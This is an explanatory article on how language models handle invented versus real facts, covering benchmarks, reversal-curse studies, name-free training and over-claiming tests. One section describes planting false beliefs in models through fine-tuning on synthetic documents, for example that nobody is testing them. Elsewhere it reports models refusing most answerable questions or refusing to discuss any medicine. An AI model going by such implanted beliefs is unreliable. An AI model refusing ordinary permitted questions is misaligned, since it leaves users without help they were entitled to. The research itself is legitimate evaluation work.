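The fairest test of reasoning gives the model all the information it needs in both the real and invented versions. In CofCa, a 2024 benchmark from Jian Wu and colleagues, models scored lower on passages with invented facts than on passages with real ones. But Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoReason* that CofCa used different passages and questions for the two conditions. The questions about invented facts may have been harder, which could account for the whole difference.

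Tighidet and colleagues therefore wrote each question once and changed only the names, numbers and dates. They started from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each, making 1,200 tasks. They then made ten invented versions of every document. Rules kept each version consistent, so if a text mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours correcting it, changing almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

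The replacements change the correct answer to a third of the questions and leave it the same for another third. The remaining questions have no answer in the document, so the model should abstain. The table covers the questions whose answer changes. It gives the range of results for the nine models tested and the number of models with a statistically reliable drop.

| Type of question | Points lost with invented content | Models with a reliable drop |
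|---|---|---|
| Find and copy a fact | 1.9–9.3 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 1.4–7.2 | 6 |
| Dates and durations | 2.6–15.6 | 5 |
| Other inferences | 7.4–15.7 | 8 |

The headline drop of 15.7 points comes from one small model on one type of question. Over all 1,200 questions, the models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

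More reasoning didn't remove the gap. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning scored 15 points higher than the other on reasoning questions with real names and 12.6 points higher on those with invented names, so its gap was wider. The gap for gpt-oss-20b was 3.1 points when it reasoned briefly and about 4.4 points when it reasoned for longer.

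Part of the loss has little to do with reasoning, because models also lost points when they only had to find a fact and copy it. When the correct answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models did reliably worse on the reasoning questions. Models may have some trouble writing unfamiliar names, as T5 seemed to with strings like "bahufowu" in the hedgehog experiments. That can't explain the losses on arithmetic questions, whose answers are numbers, but the new numbers may be harder to calculate with if they are less round than the originals.

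Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names, numbers and dates in a document. For six of the seven models they tested this way, accuracy was lowest when they replaced between 50% and 80%, and it recovered slightly when they replaced everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at full replacement. A plausible explanation is that a mixed document may contradict what the model has stored, for example by putting a real company in an invented city, while a fully invented document does not. However, the recoveries were all under one point and could be due to chance.

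*MemoReason* found a gap where *SynthWorlds* found either no gap or a reversed one, although both supplied the necessary facts. One difference is that the real documents in *MemoReason* come from Wikipedia, so models were probably trained on nearly the same text many times, whereas both versions in *SynthWorlds* were new. Models may therefore do better on the original *MemoReason* documents because the passages are familiar, not just the names. If rewording the Wikipedia texts while keeping the real names shrank the gap, familiarity with the passages would be part of the cause.

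### Puzzles in disguise

Planning puzzles allow a stricter comparison, because a program can check every step of the answer. In Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves, one block at a time, that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with uninformative names for the moves and for relations such as "on the table". According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), this kind of renaming tests whether models use common-sense knowledge to plan, and how much worse they plan without it.

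*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names each time. The model solved 27 problems with normal names, 19 with half of the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. With names replaced, it wrote more moves that were badly formed or that the rules didn't allow, but it never declined to answer.

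Some early language models couldn't solve any disguised planning problems, but that has changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and made a second version of each in which random strings replaced all the names. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the set researchers commonly used before. The table also includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

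| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved no problems when the names were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer than with normal names. On the 45 Blocksworld problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 with normal names and 31 with disguised ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did better with disguised names (39 against 35). Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the early failures on Mystery Blocksworld are now mainly of historical interest.

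Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised problems. In that reasoning, it recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, including Blocksworld, so it may have used what it had stored about them. However, this doesn't seem to explain its success. When the problems were disguised, the number it solved fell from 141 to 134 on the four kinds it never recognized and from 104 to 97 on the four it did, a loss of seven in each group.

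Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LingOly-TOO*, used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the student has to work out the rules and translate new examples. A model that has already learned some of the language, Welsh for example, can translate without working out the rules. The researchers therefore respelled each language by swapping letters consistently throughout the problem.

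Swapping letters at random could make a problem impossible to solve. The Turkish ending that means "without" appears as "-siz", "-suz", "-süz" or "-sız", depending on the vowel before it, and a student can discover this because the vowels go together in pairs. Khouja and colleagues wrote separate rules for each problem to preserve such patterns. In the Turkish problem, they swapped whole pairs of vowels.

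The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, where 1 means every answer is right. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised problems, with 0.48 overall, 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.3 on the hardest. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o got 7% of the harder-to-guess answers right in the original languages, but only 1% in the disguised versions. In one case, it produced the correct Welsh sentence.

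Some of the original problems may have been in the training data, but the drop doesn't prove this, since general knowledge of a language would have the same effect. Khouja and colleagues also found a drop on problems from the 2025 contest that were unpublished at the time, so leaked problems can't be the only cause.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. More recent tests have used new puzzles. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues gave models the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the Olympiad's jury marked the answers by the rules they use for human contestants. A model can't have memorized the solutions to new problems, but it may already know the language, so disguised spelling is still useful.

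### What else could cause a gap?

A gap between real and invented versions can have several causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model had stored the answers to the real questions | Keep the real names, change the facts in the document, and count how often the model gives the old answer |
| Familiar people and places are easier to keep apart | Change only the names, in questions whose answer stays the same |
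| Invented names split into more or odder subword pieces | Use real and invented names with similar numbers of pieces |
| The changed text reads unnaturally | Give both versions to people |
| A replacement made the problem inconsistent or unsolvable | Have a program or an expert solve the changed version |

Tighidet and colleagues checked whether the models' wrong answers came from memory. A model that ignores the document and answers from memory should give the real-world answer, such as the date of a real war when asked about its invented counterpart. Such answers made up only 1.0–3.2% of wrong answers on the reasoning questions.

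That finding rules out the simplest explanation, but stored answers could still raise the scores on the real versions. A model might answer from memory when it sees the name of a real war, then make an unrelated mistake when an invented name doesn't bring up the stored date. To check this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. A model that relied on memory would give the original numbers and dates, and the four models tested did so at an average rate of about 2–3%.

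This average may understate the problem, because it counts every question that a model never got wrong as zero. If a model made mistakes on only a fifth of the questions, an average of 3% would mean that it gave the old answer in 15% of its mistakes. Even so, models evidently used the document most of the time. Memory may still help them less directly, for example by confirming an answer they found in the text.

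Unfamiliar names can hurt a model even when it doesn't have to write them in its answer, but not every model is affected. Tighidet and colleagues changed either only the names or only the numbers and dates in 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when the names changed, while the effect of new numbers and dates was too small to detect. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the opposite pattern, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. The version of OLMo with extra reasoning training showed no reliable loss in either case.

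If familiarity with the names causes the gap, it should be larger for documents whose names are more common in the training data. The researchers checked this for the OLMo reasoning model, using Infini-gram to count the names in its training text, and found no clear relationship (r = −0.10). But all 100 documents are about famous subjects, so even the rarer names may have appeared often enough for the model to learn them well.

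The number of subword pieces in a name remains the least studied explanation for the gap. Tighidet and colleagues did not match their names on the number of pieces, and an invented name such as "Tarvien Molquesp" probably splits into more pieces than most famous names do. The invented names in *SynthWorlds*, such as "Caleb Ardent", look more like ordinary English, which might be another reason its gap disappeared. Testers could separate the effect of odd spelling from that of missing knowledge by adding a third version with common names that thousands of people share. Such names are easy for a model to process but carry almost no information about the person.

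Unnatural text affects people too. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a disguised language problem, and those with the disguised version did 5.7% worse. The best models' score fell by nearly a fifth, from 0.59 to 0.48. The results aren't fully comparable, because people received only six fairly easy problems, but they suggest that strange-looking text explains only part of the models' loss. In *SynthWorlds*, awkward wording would more likely have affected the real version, since the researchers wrote the invented documents first and then converted them into real ones.

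Replacing names can lower scores by breaking the problems. This is easiest to rule out in planning, where a conventional planner solves exactly as many problems when random strings replace the names. With ordinary text, people have to check by hand. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the *SynthWorlds* documents and found no contradictions. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the disguised language problems could still be solved in the same way. One check of *MemoReason* found 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the total at that point, which the researchers corrected. A few undetected faults would matter, because some of the gaps the researchers measured are hardly larger than 1.4%.

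### Training a model without names

A developer can also remove names from the training data instead of changing them in a test. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program to find names and replace each with a label such as "PERSON184". The same name gets the same label throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what, but it can't connect those actions with a particular person across documents. The program missed about 13% of names, and the researchers left numbers and dates unchanged.

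The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. To use a model trained without names, they replaced the names in the question and any document with labels, then put the names back into the model's answer. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion subword tokens. LAMA is a test of simple facts, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

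| Test | Trained with names | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, with a text that contains the fact | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, from memory | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |

Training without names removed nearly all of the model's ability to recall these facts, as intended, but improved its ability to find them in a text. The model also scored about five points higher on three tests of common sense, which depend on general knowledge such as how everyday objects behave. In another experiment, the models received passages from a Wikipedia search, which didn't always contain the answer. The model trained without names scored 44.9 on a set of real search-engine questions, compared with 35.7 for the model trained with names, and abstained more often (19% against 11%).

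Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model without stored facts learns to rely on the evidence it receives. The labels may also help, because each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which makes it easier to copy than a name made of several pieces, and because each shows whether the thing is a person or a place. The researchers report that their results held up when they varied how they removed names, including at test time, and take this as support for their explanation.

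If small models can read and reason at least as well without having learned any names, then the gap in ordinary models probably comes from their training rather than from a limit on what they can do with unfamiliar things. But the largest of these models had only three billion parameters, and the researchers had to train each one further for every test. Nobody has yet shown that the method improves models large enough to solve the planning or language puzzles.

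## What do models learn when they are trained on facts about invented things?

Cohen and colleagues took names out of the training text to see how well a model performs without stored facts. Other researchers instead train a model on facts about invented people and events, then test what it can do with those facts.

When researchers invent a film director and write every sentence about her, they know when the model saw each fact, how often, and in what words. They can also hold back one wording and test the model on it later. Real facts don't allow this control, because a model may have read that Paris is the capital of France many thousands of times, in dozens of languages, and nobody can find and count every mention. Someone who plants an invented fact to find out what a developer trained on also lacks this control.

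### Four tests for one fact

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Suppose that another training document says the crew filmed "A Journey Through Time" in Oslo. A tester can then check four things:

| Test | Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Daphne Barrington is the director of … | Continue a sentence from its training |
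| Paraphrase | Which film did Daphne Barrington make? | Use the fact in other words |
| Reversed question | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Get from the film to the person |
| Combination | In which city did Daphne Barrington's crew film? | Join two facts from different documents |

A model can pass the first test by reciting. The other tests show whether it can use the fact in a form it has not seen. Most people who can answer the paraphrased question can also answer the reversed one, but language models perform very differently on the two.

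### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn invented facts during pretraining. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on the usual text. Every 100 steps, they replaced a little of that text with passages about invented things, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. The model saw a passage ten times in identical words, ten times in different words, or only once.

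Each of the 120 passages came with 15 unfinished sentences. Five came from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several of its statements. After every step, the researchers measured ℓ, the log probability of the correct ending. They described forgetting by the share of the gain that the model still had after t more steps:

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before).

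An R of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it has lost all of it.

Each time the model saw a passage, ℓ rose sharply within a few steps and then fell again. The rise was largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. A model therefore learns a fact when the small gains from repeated exposures build up faster than they fade. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. More pretraining did not increase the gain, which was no larger for a copy that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens than for one that had read 170 billion.

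Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Between steps t₁ and t₂, R fell by about a × log(t₂/t₁), where a is a constant, so the model lost as much of its gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a fact comes up so rarely that each gain vanishes before the next, the gains never add up to enough for the model to state the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn little about obscure subjects. They estimated the critical interval between appearances by extending the forgetting curve, and didn't observe it directly.

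Passages repeated word for word produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the model also forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were at about the same level. Midway through pretraining, the seven-billion-parameter model's forgetting rate (a) for exact wording was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after reworded passages. For combinations, the rates were 0.20 and 0.15. Late in pretraining, however, the model forgot combinations slightly faster after reworded passages (0.19 against 0.16).

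These are all changes in probability. An ending can become many times more likely and still be too unlikely for the model ever to write, so the experiment is better evidence of how facts accumulate than of what a model could answer.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3's answers about celebrities they had invented using GPT-4. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the invented facts, that is, trained the finished model further on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, as with Daphne Barrington. For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always in the same order.

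| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a result of the scoring, since an answer had to match exactly and a long description is harder to match than a name. Scoring doesn't explain the zeros. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. It persisted in larger models and in models that had also trained on other celebrities in both orders.

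This may be because training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises the probability of the film's title after her name, but nothing in the training rule rewards a higher probability of her name after the title. A model that reads the sentence in its prompt, however, can answer in either direction.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers treat this result as tentative for two reasons that don't apply to the invented celebrities: nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal facts about private individuals.

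In a fair reversal test, the reversed statement must also follow logically from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid reversal. For example, "A robin is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a robin, so a model is correct not to infer the second from the first.

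### Different training, two separate entries

If the training rule causes the reversal curse, a different rule should weaken it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual rule but trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

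But a model that can answer in both directions may have stored two separate facts rather than one that it can use both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two kinds of fill-in-the-blank training on four reversal tests. Both worked only if the model had to predict, at some point in training, what the reversed question asks for. The researchers also found signs of two separate entries inside the models, one for each direction. This suggests that, with such training, a model learns the second direction as another fact rather than inferring it from the first.

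### Does thinking help?

Reasoning before answering might help a model overcome the reversal curse. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far stronger model than GPT-3, on facts about the invented celebrities. Without reasoning, it still failed the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

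The researchers then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, using other celebrities from the set, and its answers improved. When asked to name the record-breaking free diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through names it recalled: Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, Valerie Archer was an oceanographer, and so on. It recalled each description from the name, which was the direction it had learned, and compared the description with the question.

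So the model was guessing names and checking them, and had not learned to reverse the fact. This works only if the model produces the right name and correctly recalls the facts about that person. The model's success rate on a single attempt stayed low, well below its rate with all the training texts in its prompt.

Reasoning helped much more when the model had to combine facts. In another experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model on 7,140 documents about made-up categories. One document might say that every member of category A belongs to category B, and another that everything in B has some property. With reasoning, the model could conclude that members of A have the property nearly as well as when the documents were in its prompt. It could also do this for a second set of categories that weren't used to train it to reason. An older method, adding such conclusions to the training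 text in advance, didn't help with the second set at all. A model can thus pass the combination test while largely failing the reversed question. To combine facts, it can recall each one in the order it learned and then join them in its reasoning.

For real facts, the difference between the two directions has become small in strong models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored each fact by asking it to complete the original passage. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

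On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well on reversed questions as on forward ones, or better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That conclusion is doubtful, because a multiple-choice question supplies the name. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can take "Oasis" from the list and recall where Oasis first played, just as Gemini checked its guesses about the diver. Popular facts also tend to appear online in both orders, so a model may have learned each direction separately. The small gap is good for users, but it doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Testing that requires invented facts, and models still showed the reversal curse on those in 2026.

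### Documents against lists

The invented celebrities each have one fact, and Chang and colleagues' passages often read like science fiction. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, wanted invented facts that look like ordinary web pages. They had GPT-4o produce them in stages:

1. It wrote 100 short premises for events that never happened. Each prompt included a year and some random words, to make the premises differ.
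2. It expanded each premise into a structured list of people, places, dates and causes.
3. From each list it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
4. It wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents.

GPT-4o then tried to answer the 7,500 questions without the documents. The researchers threw out those it got right, since a model could answer them without learning anything, and removed duplicates. This left 3,036 questions.

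The researchers trained open Llama and Gemma models, with up to eight billion parameters, on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. When fiction made up half or more of the mixture, the models memorized the documents word for word. The researchers tested the models on four-choice questions that were not in the training data.

Scores rose in every model, and rose most in the larger ones. They rose least after training on the structured lists, which state the facts most plainly. The models had nearly memorized those lists, so they could recite a fact without being able to use it to answer a question.

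One explanation is that the documents are more varied. They present the same event as a headline, a complaint on social media and a safety procedure, and a model that has to predict all of these can't rely on one sequence of words. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, too, rewording the passages nearly closed the gap between exact wording and paraphrase. But there were also only about 66 lists in the training set against hundreds of documents, and because fiction always made up 5% of the mixture, the models went through the lists many more times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these factors. Training on 15 differently worded lists per event would show whether the list format itself is responsible.

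### Facts or just style?

A more serious problem affects all of these scores. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained on documents about two thirds of the events and kept the rest back. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events kept back | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

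The model improved almost as much on events that were not in its training text as on events that were. Only the difference between the two gains, about half a point or some nine questions out of 1,984, can be due to the facts themselves. Training on web text alone produced no improvement, so the fiction caused the gains, but mostly by teaching the model what this kind of fiction is like.

The answer choices made guessing easy. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon" and offers "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only Thomas Bright is a person, so a reader can choose correctly without knowing anything about the phenomenon. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the untrained model often preferred it. Learning to avoid it raised the score on both groups of events,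 but some gains remained when the researchers left those cases out.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style. This warning also applies to their comparison of documents and lists, because a model trained on invented news articles may be better at recognizing plausible answers than one trained only on lists, regardless of which facts it remembers. Experiments of this kind should include questions about events the model never trained on and subtract the gain on those questions from the total gain. Asking for a name without offering choices also helps. The 96.7% score for Uriah Hawthorne and the other celebrities can't be due to style, because nothing about "Abyssal Melodies" suggests his name.

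### Updating a model with a made-up future

Developers would like to teach a finished model about recent events without retraining it from scratch. Real news makes a poor test of such methods, because newer models have already been trained on it. Changing old facts creates conflicts with other facts the model has learned. For example, if the United Kingdom is in Oceania, it is hard to explain why British teams play in European football.

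Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, built a test called ParallelEvents from invented elections, tournaments, disasters and economic crises set between 2030 and 2035. The events are consistent, so no two typhoons strike the same place at once, and a typhoon's wind speed matches its severity. Language models drafted the events, and humans corrected about 35% of the entities in them. Some questions ask for one fact, such as the wind speed of Typhoon Kael. Others require a chain of about three facts, and causal questions ask about consequences that the facts don't state.

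The researchers inserted 542 facts into three small open models and asked 1,314 questions. Their method, Synapse, first trains a model on invented news articles. It then trains the model on pairs of answers, rewarding it for preferring a correct, reasoned answer to an outdated answer, a made-up one or a needless refusal. Synapse scored 74% with Llama 3.1 8B, 65% with Olmo 3 7B and 79% with Gemma 3 4B. Methods that put the new facts in the prompt averaged 63%, 58% and 54%, respectively.

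This seems to contradict Chaudhry and colleagues, who found that a model did best with the facts in its prompt. Much of the difference comes from the type of question. On questions about single facts, methods that put the facts in the prompt scored 91%, while Synapse often got exact numbers wrong. On causal questions, the prompt methods scored only 33%, partly because the models abstained 44% of the time. Synapse had trained its models to answer causal questions. The scoring also accepted any answer that named a relevant event and the right trend, and a model can often guess the trend from general knowledge, for example that a typhoon will reduce tourism. Synapse's lead is therefore better evidence that it taught models to attempt causal questions than that facts are more useful when learned in training. Combining training with facts in the prompt gave the best results.

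A model that has learned to answer questions about the 2030s might also answer questions about events that nobody invented. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 258 unanswerable questions, some about neighbouring events that don't appear in the data and some about details such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The table shows how often the models correctly abstained.

| Model | Before training | After training on the events | With general training data added |
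|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

Two of the three models became worse at abstaining after training on the events, even though about 40% of the answer pairs rewarded abstention. Mixing in general examples of good answers reversed the decline fully in Llama but only slightly in Olmo.

### Implanted false facts and the sense of what is real

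Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves. They often do this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of documents that treat the false statement as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured a side effect of this training, a change in the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

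They made up 24 things, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and matched each with a real one of the same type, here olivine and the Irrawaddy River. They asked the model whether each was real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

They averaged p over nine versions of the prompt. The separation score is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the invented ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the model does not distinguish between them.

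The researchers trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. As an alternative, they trained one copy on documents about 1,025 facts, most of them false. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact in a special tag. They wanted this single model to treat as true whatever false fact the tag contained.

| Model | Separation | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things |
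|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Trained with each fact in the prompt | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |

After training on one false fact, the models were as sure as before that olivine is real. They became worse at telling real things from invented ones only because they accepted more invented things as real. None of the 24 invented things was the subject of the training, so the models had learned something broader than the false fact, perhaps that confident text about unfamiliar things is usually true. They still recognized famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925, compared with 0.992 for the original model.

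The alternative method kept most of the separation. A likely reason is that the fact in the prompt already accounted for the false statements in each document, so the model could learn to accept them there without changing its view of the world. But its training also included true facts and ordinary questions answered by the original model, which the 25 single-fact models didn't have. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences preserved the separation. One drawback was that under repeated challenge, the alternative model gave up its false beliefs more readily than the single-fact models did.

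The real things in the test are mostly well known, so a model could score highly by calling every unfamiliar name fictional, which would be wrong for an obscure real river. The prompt also allows only two answers, so the test doesn't show whether a model that leans towards "real" for the Ondari River would describe its course if asked where it flows, or say that it doesn't know.

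## What do models say when asked about things that do not exist?

Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things like the Ondari River were real or fictional. Psychologists have asked people similar questions since the 1970s, and their scoring method also works for language models.

### The over-claiming questionnaire

In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with a list of items that didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was exaggerating. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues built a broader test on this idea in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). People rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, on a scale from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. A fifth of the items are foils, which look like the rest but don't exist. The physical science page, for example, mixes "nebula" and "photon" with "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of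 parallax".

Claiming to know a real item is a *hit*, and claiming to know a foil is a *false alarm*. Paulhus and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 137 Canadian students. If any rating above 0 counts as a claim, the students had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 25%.

Neither rate means much by itself. A person who claims to know everything gets every possible hit, and a person who claims to know nothing has no false alarms. Signal detection theory combines the two rates:

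d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, that real items feel more familiar on average, and that people say "I know it" whenever the feeling passes their own threshold. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the average real item and the average foil, in standard deviations. For the students, d′ is −0.15 − (−0.67) = 0.52, so they could distinguish real items from foils, but not well.

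A person with a lower threshold has more hits and more false alarms, but the same d′. A second formula measures the threshold itself:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A higher c means a more cautious person. Paulhus and colleagues found that students with a high d′ tended to do well on an IQ test, while those with a low c tended to score high on narcissism.

The threshold also depends on the instructions. Students claimed to know less after reading a warning that some of the items didn't exist. In another experiment, students claimed to know more when asked to make a good impression, even though the researchers had warned all of them about the nonexistent items.

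Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5 to measure its tendency to make things up. The model scored perfectly both times, and Speed dropped the test. The answers may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, because the 2003 paper prints a page of the questionnaire and identifies the foils on it, though Speed thought such tests were too hard to find for this to matter much. GPT-3.5 may also have done well because the questionnaire only requires it to rate how familiar an item is. Models do much worse when asked what something like cholarine does.

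### A perfect score from a useless model

Suppose a tester asks four models about 100 real things and 100 invented ones. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Model | Real things it recognizes | Invented things it accepts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 60 | 5 | 1.90 |
| Balanced | 90 | 10 | 2.56 |

On the invented things alone, the first model has a perfect score and the last comes third. But the first model would also deny that Paris exists. Its d′ is 0 because it treats real and invented things alike. (Strictly, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so testers move such rates slightly inwards before calculating.)

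*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, all now fairly old, on 9,950 invented names. The researchers made 8,000 of these, such as the supposed animal "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against databases of real names. The other 1,950 were businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Because a language model often recognizes its own inventions, the researchers had two models propose these names and a third combine them. They also searched the web to check that the names didn't exist.

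A separate test used 5,000 short questions about facts in Wikipedia, which the models had presumably trained on. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Accepted invented names | Refused answerable questions | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 8% | 17% |

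Llama-3.1-8B had the second-best score of the 13 models on invented names, but it also refused most questions about real things. Its d′, which measures how well its responses separate real things from invented ones, is only about 0.2 if every attempt to answer a real question counts as a hit. The figure is 1.3 for Llama-3.1-405B and 1.9 for GPT-4o. These figures are rough, because a model may know a subject well and still refuse a question about an obscure detail, and because an attempt can be wrong, as 45% of GPT-4o's were. Even so, GPT-4o was much better than Llama-3.1-8B at treating real and invented things differently, although it accepted three times as many invented names.

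Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Their good scores on invented medicines therefore don't show whether the models could tell them from real ones.

All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones (66% versus 19% for GPT-4o). The mixed names are made of real parts that have meanings, such as "lusitanica", which means "Portuguese". There are also so many real species that an unfamiliar Latin name is usually genuine, whereas a model has less information for judging an unfamiliar bookstore.

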